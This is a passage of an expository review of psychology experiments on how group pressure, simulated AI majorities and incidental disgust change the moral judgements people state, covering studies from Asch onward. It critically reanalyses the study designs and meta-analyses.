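# How Emotional Pressure, Identity and Status Change the Moral Judgements People State

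## What a stated moral judgement is and how pressure on it is measured

A moral judgement is a verdict on whether an act is right or wrong, or on what somebody ought to do. Psychologists collect moral judgements by asking people for them, as do some AI developers, who use the answers to train a system or check its values. This method records what people say, and experiments going back to the 1950s show that what people say depends partly on who is listening, what others have already answered, whose act is in question and how hard somebody is pressing them.

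In *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023), volunteers judged the following case over Zoom. A small hospital admits five people badly hurt in a car accident, who will have serious health problems for life unless they get new organs. Another patient has been in a coma for weeks and will probably not wake up. A surgeon learns that a colleague plans to end that patient's life support and take the organs. The volunteers were asked whether it is acceptable for the surgeon to stop the colleague. Some answered alone. Others answered fifth, after four people on the call had all said no. Those four were confederates, actors who pose as participants and give scripted answers.

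Someone who would say yes when asked alone might well say no on that call. The no is a *stated judgement*, the moral verdict a person gives when asked, aloud or in writing. It doesn't show whether the person's *held judgement*, the verdict they accept privately, has also changed. The four others may have persuaded the volunteer, or the volunteer may still think the surgeon should step in but have said no to avoid being the odd one out. Nobody can observe a held judgement directly. The closest researchers can get is an anonymous answer that has no consequences for the person giving it, and that is still a stated judgement.

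### Why people go along with others

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named two kinds of influence on judgement. *Normative influence* is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", which in practice means changing an answer to gain approval or avoid rejection. *Informational influence* is influence to accept what one gets from others "as evidence about reality". It doesn't require social pressure. Deutsch and Gerard point out that a person might revise a guess about the length of a line after reading a trusted measuring instrument. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* adds that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, so the judgement a person holds changes along with the one they state. Under normative influence, the stated judgement can change while the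 held one stays the same.

Both ideas grew out of an experiment on judging the length of lines. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated a male college student in a group of confederates, who were working with the experimenter, and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The student answered second to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The 37 students who judged the lines without a group made errors less than 1% of the time, while the 123 who faced the group made errors on 36.8% of those 12 rounds. About a quarter of the 123 never gave in, and about another quarter gave in on eight or more rounds.

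In Asch (1955), *Opinions and Social Pressure*, people gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did. Adding more opponents made little further difference. One ally who gave the right answers cut the errors to a quarter of their usual number.

Deutsch and Gerard used the same task to separate the two influences. Their 101 students each faced 24 rounds on which the others were wrong. Students sitting with three confederates copied the error 7.08 times on average. Students behind partitions, who pressed a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, copied it 5.92 times. Another set of students behind partitions were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they copied it 12.47 times. The lights were no better evidence than before, but these students now had teammates, and seven of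 the fifteen said without being asked that they felt obliged to them.

Deutsch and Gerard attributed the errors that students still made when anonymous to informational influence. This is plausible, but some students did not realise they were anonymous, so normative influence probably still caused a small share of the 5.92 errors. Each of these conditions also had only 13 to 15 students.

### What yielding looks like from the inside

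Asch interviewed his subjects straight after the session and found that they had yielded in different ways. A very few showed *distorted perception*, insisting that every answer they gave had looked right to them. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to them and thought it more likely that they had adopted the majority's answer without noticing. In *distorted judgement*, subjects saw the correct line but concluded that the group must know better. One who yielded ten times said that his own choice often still looked best, "but I figured they were right". In *distorted action*, subjects saw the lines clearly and did not think the group's answer was better, but gave it anyway to avoid seeming peculiar.

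Distorted action is almost purely normative influence, and it leaves the held judgement unchanged. Distorted judgement is mostly informational influence. Some students in the interviews had also come to believe that the majority was right, but kept reporting what they saw because they thought honesty required it. Their stated answers hardly changed (the two whom Asch quotes at length gave in once each), although their private confidence had collapsed. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the majority had barely affected them.

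Asking people whether the pressure affected their answers is also unreliable. When Asch asked 58 subjects how often they had answered against their own first choice, they underestimated by four errors on average, and those who had yielded most gave the least accurate estimates.

Asch could show a student the cards again, and the student would now pick the right line. An answer to the dilemma of the surgeon and the comatose patient cannot be checked this way. Several teams have since replaced the lines with moral dilemmas, but they have to infer a person's held judgement from how that person answers when the group is absent.

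### The usual questions, and what they miss

One standard test is the *sacrificial dilemma*, in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a switch would divert it towards one person instead. Accepting the harm because it produces the better outcome is called the *utilitarian response*, and rejecting it because it breaks a moral rule is called the *deontological response*. Researchers often ask participants for a yes or no answer.

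A yes or no is easy to count, but it doesn't show how strongly the person holds the judgement, so it misses pressure that moves someone from certain to barely convinced. It also doesn't show the person's reason. In the hospital case, a no might come from weighing five people's health against one life, or from reluctance to report a colleague. The question's wording can also reverse what the answer means. In this case, yes is the deontological response because the question is about *stopping* the harm.

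The other common instrument is a short story about an act, followed by a scale on which participants rate how wrong it was. Ratings can show small shifts that a yes-or-no answer would miss. But a move from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale may not mean that a participant's verdict has changed, and two people who think an act is equally wrong may rate it differently. A rating also doesn't commit participants to a view about what should be done.

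A more serious weakness of both instruments is that the answers have no consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, cite the objection that participants often don't take such tasks seriously enough to respond as they would in real life. The objection applies to most of the evidence in this field, and the problem could make the measured effect of pressure too large or too small. People may give up an opinion about an imaginary trolley more easily than a real conviction, or they may feel less need to please anybody over it.

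### Reading an experiment

*Effect size d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) cites an average effect size of 0.89 across 125 Asch-type experiments, a large effect.

*Preregistration* means that researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so that they cannot pick whichever result came out best. *Replication* means running a study again with new participants to see whether the result returns. Asch's conformity result has been replicated. FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 2023 experiment by Franzen and Mader with 210 participants and five confederates per session. Half the participants earned a Swiss franc for each line they judged correctly. Capuano and Chekroun put the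 experiment's conformity rate at 33%, close to Asch's.

Experiments on pressure use two basic designs. In a *comparison between groups*, researchers randomly assign people to answer with or without pressure, then compare the two groups' answers. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues preregistered a study of this kind with 120 adults. They had calculated that 50 people per group would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting a 15% shift in answers. This design cannot identify whose answers the pressure changed. In a *before-and-after comparison*, the same people answer before and after the pressure, so researchers can see which individuals changed their answers.

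Giving a first answer may change the second. Deutsch and Gerard had some students write down their own judgement of each line before the confederates spoke, on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect. Errors in the face-to-face setting fell from 7.08 to 1.67. A before-and-after study that asks people to record their first answers may therefore weaken the effect it is meant to measure.

### A simple model

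It helps to write the problem as a sum:

**stated answer = held judgement + effect of the situation + random variation**

The held judgement here is the one the person brings to the question. The effect of the situation is whatever the audience, the group or the questioner adds. It includes informational influence, even though a person who has been persuaded then holds a new judgement. Random variation is any difference between occasions that has no relevant cause, such as a passing mood, a misread word or an arbitrary choice between two options that seem equally good.

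Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate an act on a seven-point scale in front of an audience that pushes every answer half a point towards "wrong", and that random variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single answer is then nearly useless. Averaging helps because random errors in opposite directions cancel, so the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. It is about 0.15 points with 100 answers and 0.015 with 10,000. But averaging does not reduce the audience's effect, because it shifts every answer in the same direction. The average of 10,000 answers is therefore very precise but still half a point too far towards "wrong". If the audience had pushed half the answers up and half down by the same amount, those pushes would have cancelled too. The same arithmetic applies when the answers are used to train an AI system.

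Random slips in yes/no answers don't cancel completely, because they pull a lopsided result towards the middle. If 90% of people think an act is wrong and one answer in ten flips at random, the measured share will be 82%, however many people answer.

### How much answers change with no pressure at all

The random part is large. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave six sacrificial dilemmas to members of an online panel, nearly all of them British, and again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. In each dilemma one person's death would save five, and participants rated the action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Among the 288 people in the final sample, 49% of ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, from saying the agent should act to saying the agent should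 not, or the reverse. This share ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Just over half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

The evidence mostly suggests that these people had not thought it over and changed their minds. When 241 of them came back for a third round, those who had switched before were more likely to switch again, which is not usually what happens after a considered change of mind. Only 16% reported having changed their mind about any dilemma through reflection or discussion, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether the instability comes from moral judgement itself or from the way the study measured it. The distinction makes little difference when estimating the effect of pressure, since both kinds of noise end up in the answers.

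In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned people many more times, and about a different kind of choice. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain and how many dependents each had. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with their positions and details shuffled. The samples were small, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, after the researchers dropped those who had answered fewer than half the questions.

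When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people made their own usual choice about 99% of the time. On the pairs meant to be controversial, they departed from it 12–14% of the time in the larger study and 5–10% in the smaller one, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people always made the same choice on all six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over their out-of-character answers to the controversial pairs than over their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each fact, and people were least consistent when those weights put the two patients nearly level. This is to be expected under the model, because a small random variation can only change the answer when the patients are already nearly level.

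These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% for sacrificial dilemmas. Someone who randomly departs from their usual choice 13% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 23% of the time.

Suppose that 100 people answer a dilemma, hear a unanimous group disagree a week later, answer again, and 20 switch sides. Going by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's average, about 14 would have switched anyway. Switches towards the group's view can also happen by chance. If 90 of the 100 first said yes, most random switches will go from yes to no because there are more yeses to lose, and a group of confederates saying no will appear to have persuaded people it did not influence. To estimate how many switches to subtract, researchers need similar people who answer the same question twice and hear from nobody in between.

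## Conforming to a group

Hardly any experiments on moral conformity have included such people. Most compare groups instead. Kundu and Cummins did so in 2013, in a small experiment that replaced Asch's lines with moral dilemmas. According to *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), the participants' verdicts moved towards the confederates', both on acts that people normally allow and on acts they normally condemn.

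Lisciandra, Postma-Nilsenová and Colombo published another version the same year, with less uniform results. Their participants conformed when they answered aloud after the confederates but, according to Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, not when they only read the confederates' answers on a screen and typed their own. They conformed less on moral norms than on social norms and norms of decency. According to Fedorov's *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity* (2024), Kim and colleagues found in 2016 that preschool children also conformed less on moral questions than on questions of social convention. The children conformed about as much on moral questions as on visual ones, and conformity fell with age.

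Capuano and Chekroun also cite Goodmon and colleagues, whose participants judged three possible sanctions in a sexual harassment case and agreed 46% of the time with sanctions considered inappropriate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of participants would have approved of those sanctions on their own.

### Eight dilemmas on a video call

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues reported their results for each dilemma separately, so readers can see where the group had an effect. Each volunteer judged twelve cases. On eight, the four confederates unanimously gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. The other four were fillers, meant to hide the pattern. The confederates disagreed on three of these and all gave the obvious answer on the fourth. When the researchers questioned the volunteers afterwards, none had realised that the study was about conformity.

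The table gives the percentage of volunteers who answered yes. The p-value is the probability of a shift at least that large if the group had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, estimates the share of people who went along with the group among those who would have disagreed with it if asked alone.

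| Is it acceptable to... | Group said | Yes, alone | Yes, with group | p (one-sided) | Would-be dissenters who went along |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take a healthy man's organs by force to save five patients? | Yes | 0% | 15% | .003 | 15% |
| let a daughter be sexually exploited for money to feed the family? | Yes | 0% | 17% | .001 | 17% |
| stop a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two patients nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% | .004 | 19% |
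| stop a waiter from serving a tyrant a dish that would kill him? | Yes | 60% | 68% | .223 | 20% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing? | No | 78% | 62% | .037 | 21% |
| stop a police partner from torturing a suspected art thief? | No | 77% | 63% | .082 | 18% |
| shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of the crew have enough air? | No | 68% | 57% | .129 | 16% |
| stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs? | No | 70% | 60% | .169 | 14% |

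None of the volunteers who answered alone accepted the forced transplant, but 15% accepted it after four strangers had said yes. That is about nine people if the 120 volunteers were split evenly between the two conditions.

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues label these figures "utilitarian responses", which cannot be right for all eight. In the coma case, stopping the colleague is the deontological response, so the confederates, who said no, gave the utilitarian one. If 70% and 60% were shares of utilitarian responses, the volunteers would have moved away from the group, but the researchers report that every difference was towards it. The figures make sense as shares of yes answers. The mislabelling means that only four of the dilemmas (the forced transplant, the daughter, the bombing and the submarine) can be used to test whether people yield more readily to utilitarian groups or to deontological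 ones, but it does not weaken the evidence for conformity.

Four of the eight shifts were not significant, even though the researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for movement towards the group and so make significance easier to reach. On ordinary two-sided tests, the bombing case would not be significant either (p ≈ .07), leaving only the three cases in which almost everyone who answered alone said no. This pattern could easily be read as showing that groups can sway people's judgements about atrocities but not about closely balanced cases.

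The last column suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the group had a similar effect in every dilemma but the effect was easier to detect in some than in others. Between 14% and 21% of the would-be dissenters went along in each dilemma. Nine people saying yes stands out when nobody says yes alone, but a drop of about the same size from 77% could easily be due to chance differences between the people assigned to each condition. The researchers also analysed all eight dilemmas together, which they had not preregistered, and found a clear effect of the group (p = .004).

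About one in six people who would otherwise have disagreed with the group went along with it, roughly half the rate among Asch's students. The researchers had expected more conformity than Asch found, because dilemmas are harder and more subjective than comparing lines. The one-in-six figure assumes that nobody moved away from the group's view, and the eight estimates are probably so close partly by luck, since each condition had so few people. The figure also comes from volunteers who had nothing to lose by agreeing. When Franzen and Mader paid people for judging lines correctly, errors fell from 33% to 25%, according to PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023). Researchers can't offer the same reward for dilemmas, because they have no agreed correct answer.

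The volunteers in the control condition also had no other participants on the call, so the presence of a group might have changed people's answers regardless of what the group said. People gave much the same answers to the fillers with and without the group, which is some evidence against this. But nearly everyone agreed on the fillers anyway, so there was little room for a difference.

### Does it matter which side the majority takes?

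In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) used invented statistics instead of a group. They showed participants trolley-type dilemmas along with figures on how earlier participants had supposedly answered. Some saw a majority favouring the deontological response, others saw a majority favouring the utilitarian one (which Bostyn and Roets call "consequentialist"), and a control group saw no statistics. In two studies, with 91 and 392 people, participants moved strongly towards deontological majorities and hardly at all towards utilitarian ones.

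Bostyn and Roets explain this by reputation. People tend to trust someone who refuses to sacrifice a person for the greater good, so participants are less willing to appear utilitarian than deontological. This would be normative influence, and it assumes that participants care how their answers make them look even when only a researcher is likely to read them.

Fedorov then found the opposite in Russia. His participants judged 18 dilemmas online. Twelve came with a made-up majority of 75–85%, and six fillers came with a near-even split. In an experiment with 72 people and a repeat with 130, he detected conformity to utilitarian majorities but not to deontological ones. Across both samples, a utilitarian majority added about 1.1 utilitarian answers out of twelve, while a deontological majority removed about 0.3.

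These numbers do not establish an asymmetry. One shift was significant and the other was not, but that does not show that the two shifts differ. The gap between them is about 0.8 answers, and with a standard error of about 0.4 on each shift, a gap that size can easily arise by chance.

Fedorov also noticed that, in his dilemmas, a utilitarian majority had more answers it could change than a deontological majority did. The typical participant gave only four utilitarian answers out of twelve, which left eight answers for a utilitarian majority to change and four for a deontological one. If one in six of those answers changes, as on the Polish video call, the expected shifts are 1.3 and 0.7 answers, which is not far from what he found.

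In a further experiment with 143 people, he therefore set the majority against whichever answer most people gave without pressure. This time both kinds of majority swayed participants about equally. Pressure roughly doubled the odds that a participant would give more of the majority's answers than somebody in the control group. The groups differed significantly on 11 of the 18 dilemmas with pressure and on none of the nine fillers.

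Fedorov chose the direction of pressure from the answers of the first 50 people in the control group, then used the same group for the comparison. If those 50 happened to lean one way on a dilemma, the results would show some false conformity. But he later collected answers from 50 more people without pressure, and these did not differ significantly from the control group's answers on any dilemma.

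Fedorov makes two criticisms of the original studies. First, Bostyn and Roets used no fillers, and participants who see an overwhelming utilitarian majority ten times in a row may stop believing the statistics. Second, their smaller sample was 82% women. In Fedorov's third experiment, women responded about half as strongly as men to utilitarian majorities, though he could establish this only for dilemmas told in the third person. The second criticism doesn't explain the results of the larger study, in which 190 of the 392 participants were women.

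In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz (2022) planned to give Bostyn and Roets's ten dilemmas to adults in Britain. They described the results in an abstract for a conference talk, *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, which the programme lists as withdrawn. They found the asymmetry again in a direct repeat of the original procedure with 242 people, which makes it harder to dismiss the original result as an accident. In a second dataset of 483 people, participants answered each dilemma for themselves before they saw the statistics, and majorities on both sides then shifted their answers. This is odd, since Deutsch and Gerard had found that people conform less when they write down an answer first, but it suggests that a small change of procedure is enough to remove the asymmetry.

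Some evidence also suggests that people who lean utilitarian conform more strongly and more often than people who lean deontological. Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022) quotes this finding from a paper by Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory. If this holds up, a deontological majority has an advantage, because the people it needs to win over are more easily swayed.

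Later experiments mostly show that people conform to both utilitarian and deontological groups. Fedorov and Steshova (2025), in *Online Moral Conformity Revisited*, adapted the Polish video-call study for 104 young Russians, using different cases, and found that participants followed both kinds of confederate. Fedorov (2025), in *Moral Conformity and Individual Traits*, exposed the same 252 people to both kinds of majority and found no difference in how far they conformed. On the four clearly labelled dilemmas in the Polish study, participants shifted 15 and 17 points towards a utilitarian group and 11 and 16 points towards a deontological one.

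People conform to majorities on either side, so the asymmetry does not hold for moral judgement in general. It may still occur under one procedure. The evidence against it comes largely from Fedorov, who ran or co-wrote all of the Russian experiments described so far.

### Do people change their minds or only their words?

An experiment that records only one answer per dilemma cannot separate the judgement people state from the one they hold. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) recorded three answers. They asked American psychology students how strongly they supported or opposed using "stress techniques", such as sleep deprivation, waterboarding and hanging people by ropes in painful positions, to interrogate suspected terrorists. The scale ran from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). The analysis included only students who opposed the techniques, because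 the sample contained too few supporters.

In the laboratory, each student was told that they would meet four others briefly by computer, then discuss torture with them face to face and draft a joint statement. The four others were not real. Their opinions on torture appeared on the screen about ten seconds apart: strong support, moderate support, slight support, strong support. The student always answered last, then clicked a button that supposedly cut the connection to the group and answered the same question again in private. For some students, the third group member slightly opposed torture instead.

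Seven of the 170 students suspected that the group was fake, and the researchers left them out. The averages for the remaining 163 were:

| When the student answered | Average position |
|---|---|
| Before the session | −2.28 |
| To the group | −0.20 |
| In private, straight afterwards | −0.23 |

The students went from firm opposition to near neutrality. When they answered in front of the group, 80% expressed less opposition than before, 17% expressed the same amount and 2% expressed more. Their answers hardly moved back when the group could no longer see them. Aramovich and colleagues conclude that the majority had influenced what students thought as well as what they said, because students who had only wanted to avoid a quarrel should have returned towards their original score of −2.28 in private.

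There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Every student faced a majority in favour of torture, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without one. The researchers had also selected students who opposed torture, so some of the change may be *regression to the mean*. Some people picked for an extreme answer will have given a more extreme one than usual that day, and their next answer tends to be closer to the average of the people they were picked from. Many of the students also started at or near the end of the scale, so they had little or no room to move except towards the group.

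Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain most of the students' two-point drop, which took them almost to neutral. Regression moves people towards the average of the pool they came from, and this pool was presumably opposed to torture on average, since it had too few supporters to analyse.

Comparing the two versions of the group gives better evidence. Students in both had passed the same selection, so regression to the mean should have affected them about equally. Yet after the researchers adjusted for differences in earlier attitudes, students who saw one mild dissenter stayed more opposed to torture than students in the other version, by 0.86 points in front of the group and 0.81 points in private. What the others said therefore changed the students' answers, including their private ones.

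Those private answers may not show what students really believed. Students gave them moments after committing themselves in front of the group, and they still expected to meet that group and defend a position. Someone who has just told four people "slightly support" may repeat it in private to stay consistent or to prepare for the discussion. Public and private answers correlated at .91, which could mean that students believed their public answers or that they were only repeating them. Asking students privately a week later, with no meeting ahead, would have been a much better test.

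Real discussion does seem to affect the moral judgements people give later. *Compromising on Moral Issues* describes two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas individually and as a group. The groups' verdicts moved further towards the view most members already held, and the paper reports that these verdicts also changed the individual judgements people gave afterwards. But people in a real group exchange arguments as well as verdicts, so the later change need not come from conformity.

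### Who resists

Aramovich and colleagues had expected some students to resist the group because of *moral conviction*, the sense that one's view on an issue rests on basic right and wrong. They thought it should weaken both kinds of influence. People with strong convictions tend to keep their distance from those who disagree with them morally, so they have less reason to want their approval. They also experience their view as something like a fact, so other people's opinions give them little information about the issue.

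Before the session, students rated from 1 to 5 how far their view of torture reflected their core moral values. For each extra point of conviction, they moved 0.32 points less towards the group, in public and in private. This held after the researchers accounted for how certain students were, how important the issue was to them and how religious their view was. Conviction made a similar difference whether or not the student had an ally.

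The effect is modest. Conviction accounted for an extra 2% of the variation in students' answers. On these figures, an otherwise average student with the highest possible conviction would still have moved about 1.7 points, against 2.1 for the average student. It is also possible that people with strong convictions give steadier answers from one occasion to the next, and would have moved less even without a group. A control group that faced no pressure would have settled this question too.

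Hornsey and colleagues studied counter-conformity, their term for moving away from a majority. As Aramovich and colleagues describe the studies, from 2003 and 2007, students learned that most of their fellow students either shared or opposed their view on a social issue. Those with strong moral convictions said they were more willing to speak out when they believed they were in the minority. In the 2007 study, however, this effect appeared only in their intentions, not in their behaviour. The 2% who became more opposed to torture in front of the group suggest that open defiance is rare, although students who had started at −3 could not have moved further in that direction on the scale.

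Badiev (2025), in *Personality factors of moral conformity in solving moral dilemmas*, did find some movement away from the majority, but only when the majority was deontological. Like Fedorov, he found no link between conformity and personality traits or ethical outlook. In Fedorov's study, 34% of the 252 participants clearly conformed in at least one direction. So people differ a good deal in how much they conform, but the usual questionnaires do not seem to predict who will.

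### Avatars and simulated AI

If people conform only to win approval, a majority of machines should have little influence on them. Bocian and colleagues tested this with judgements of character, starting with human confederates. In their first study, 103 Polish students, nearly all women, read 20 short scenes online and said whether the person in each was mainly good or mainly bad. Most of the scenes showed mild wrongs, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula over bad grades or a head cheerleader booing her own school's team. About two weeks later, each student judged the scenes again, aloud, after three confederates who always gave the opposite of that student's earlier answer. The students changed 43% of their answers.

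Then 138 British students did the same in virtual reality, where three avatars displayed their verdicts on a whiteboard. Students who believed people controlled the avatars changed 30% of their answers. Those who believed an AI controlled them changed 26%, and the difference could easily be chance. Bocian and colleagues take this as a sign of informational influence, since people seem to have little reason to want an AI's approval.

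But neither study had a control group that answered twice without pressure. Because the group always contradicted the student's earlier answer, any change counted as conformity, including changes that would have happened anyway, and there may have been many of those. Without any pressure, 14% of answers to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas switched sides within about a week, and up to about 23% of answers to the controversial kidney choices would too. Bocian and colleagues had picked ambivalent scenes, on which answers should be especially unstable. The 43% probably includes some real conformity. The 26% and 30% may include very little, in which case the similar results for human and AI avatars are no evidence of why people conform. Bocian and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group but argue that moral judgements are stable over short periods, citing Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong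 among others.

Their significance tests do not fill the gap. For each scene they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched from good to bad with the number who switched from bad to good. If a group sways equal numbers in each direction, the test shows no significant effect, however many people it sways. In the scene with the booing cheerleader, 56 of the 103 students changed their answers and p was .894, while in another scene only 29 changed and p was .024.

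The drop from 43% with people in the room to 30% with human-run avatars is also hard to interpret, because the two groups of students came from different countries and one group answered aloud while the other pressed a trigger on a game controller.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 participants in Russia to judge 18 dilemmas on a scale from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary". A control group did so without any influence. Others joined a video call with six confederates. The rest heard what they believed was an autonomous AI system, but a member of the research team was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. For some of these participants the "AI" gave only its verdict, and for others it added a sentence or two of justification, for example that an option would save more lives. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the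 "AI" gave answers chosen to go against accepted norms.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons sways people about as much as a human majority does, and more than an AI that gives none. They never test this against the control group. Their main analysis compares only the three groups under pressure, so it can show that those groups differed but not that any of them conformed. They do include the control group in their analysis of mood, and find that participants under pressure felt no worse afterwards than those without it.

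A deeper problem is that the measure of conformity, as the paper describes it, is reversed. Venerina and colleagues calculated the average distance between each participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" answers, which they say they took from the control group, and treated a small distance as high conformity. The averages were 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the reasoning AI and 1.56 with the plain AI. But someone whose ratings stay close to those of unpressured people has conformed less. Taken literally, the figures mean that participants conformed most with the plain AI and least with the human group. The published ranking could be right if "predicted" refers to the scripted answers, but the paper's description doesn't support that reading. Some distance would also appear without any influence, because people disagree about dilemmas. The paper does not report the control group's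 own average distance, which would have shown how much.

The comparison between spoken and written answers does not depend on this measure. Participants spoke each answer aloud and then entered it on an individual form. With the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the reasoning AI and 0.8% with the plain AI. The 56% looks like what Asch called distorted action, on a large scale, because people said one thing to the group and wrote down another. A participant who heard only the AI explained why they had not done this, saying "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." But 56% is well above the rate at which Asch's students conformed at all, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

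It also fits poorly with the torture experiment, where public and private answers were nearly identical. The Russian participants had no discussion ahead of them and no stated position to defend, which may partly explain the difference. If so, the students' private answers in the torture experiment are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they appear.

Venerina and colleagues infer from the 2.6% that the reasoning AI had truly changed people's minds. But a person whom the AI had not influenced would also say and write the same thing, which is how they explain the plain AI's 0.8%.

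## Induced emotion and emotional appeals

In most conformity experiments, the group gives its verdicts with little feeling. Outside the laboratory, people who want a particular moral answer often get upset, and the person they are asking may already be upset. "Emotional pressure" can therefore mean three things. The person judging may feel an emotion unrelated to the question, which psychologists call an *incidental emotion*. The person may be under stress while judging. Or someone else may show anger, hurt or outrage to get the verdict they want. Only the last is pressure in the ordinary sense, but the best-known experiments are about incidental emotion, particularly disgust.

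### Disgust that has nothing to do with the case

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that "moral intuitions (including moral emotions) come first and directly cause moral judgments". On this view, someone who hears about incest feels a flash of revulsion, immediately judges it wrong, and thinks up reasons afterwards. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work had previously dominated the field, treated moral judgement mainly as reasoning.

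Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* why disgust became the test case. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong, so harsher judgements from angry people are weak evidence that the feeling itself affects judgement. Disgust can come from something unrelated, such as a bad smell. If the smell makes people judge a shoplifter more harshly, the disgust itself must be the cause.

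The first experiments seemed to show this. In 2005, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or "often". These people then rated the acts in short stories as more immoral when the stories contained their word. In 2008, Schnall and colleagues released a novelty "fart spray" near some participants, sat others at a filthy desk, asked others to write about a disgusting experience, and showed others a film scene in which a drug addict digs through a filthy toilet. The spray made people condemn wrongdoing more, but the other methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies. In a pilot study, having participants put their arms into a gooey substance made no difference. Schnall and colleagues suggested that people discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source.

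In a 2011 study by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 57 participants drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water, then judged six acts, such as a man eating his dead dog and a politician taking bribes. The tonic drinkers judged the acts more harshly than the water drinkers (d = 1.09) and the punch drinkers (d = 1.22). If these figures were right, a bitter drink would sway people more than a unanimous group does in the average Asch-type experiment (d = 0.89). But only 15 of the people analysed had drunk the tonic.

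Landy and Goodwin then did a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies into one average. They included only experiments that induced disgust unrelated to the acts being judged, and they asked for unpublished results too. The average effect across 50 experiments was d = 0.11. It was 0.17 in the 31 published experiments and 0.03 in the 19 unpublished ones. This gap could be chance (p = .09), but it is also what *publication bias* would produce, since studies that find an effect tend to be published more often than studies that don't.

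Landy and Goodwin corrected for this bias with a method called trim and fill. If no studies are missing from a set, the small ones should scatter evenly above and below the average. The small published experiments on disgust clustered on the high side, so the method added ten hypothetical experiments on the low side, which brought the average down to −0.01. This correction assumes that the imbalance comes from missing studies, but some of it could be a real difference if the smaller experiments used stronger sources of disgust. The unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin collected also averaged close to zero, and that figure doesn't depend on the assumption.

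Even an estimated effect of 0.11 may be too high, because many of the methods also invite disapproval. Viewers may disapprove of the addict in the film, and people at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter who put them there. That disapproval could then affect how they rate other people. A test that avoided this problem would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

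Landy and Goodwin found larger effects for tastes and smells than for pictures, and almost none for imagined disgust. But Eskine's experiment contributed heavily to that pattern, because its effect was the third largest they collected.

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated Eskine's experiment with 1,137 participants in 11 studies at eight universities in the United States and Europe. Each laboratory preregistered its plans. The tonic disgusted people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, against 1.4 for water. But their average ratings of wrongness, on a 100-point scale, were 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Tests showed that the tonic's differences from water and from punch were both smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. The original experiment had suggested that the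 tonic affected conservatives more than liberals. Ghelfi and colleagues found no sign of this, though they had few conservatives to test.

Two of their results look more favourable to the disgust theory. First, they report a regression in which the tonic led to significantly harsher ratings than water. But because of how they coded the three drinks, the term they tested compares the water group with the average of all three groups. Second, among the 543 people who had no idea what the hypothesis was, ratings averaged 72.4 after the tonic and 67.9 after water, a significant difference. But they averaged 72.2 after fruit punch, which hardly anybody found disgusting. Tonic drinkers also guessed what the study was about more often than water drinkers, so this comparison leaves out more of them, and the remaining groups are no longer randomly assigned.

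### Why a newer meta-analysis disagrees

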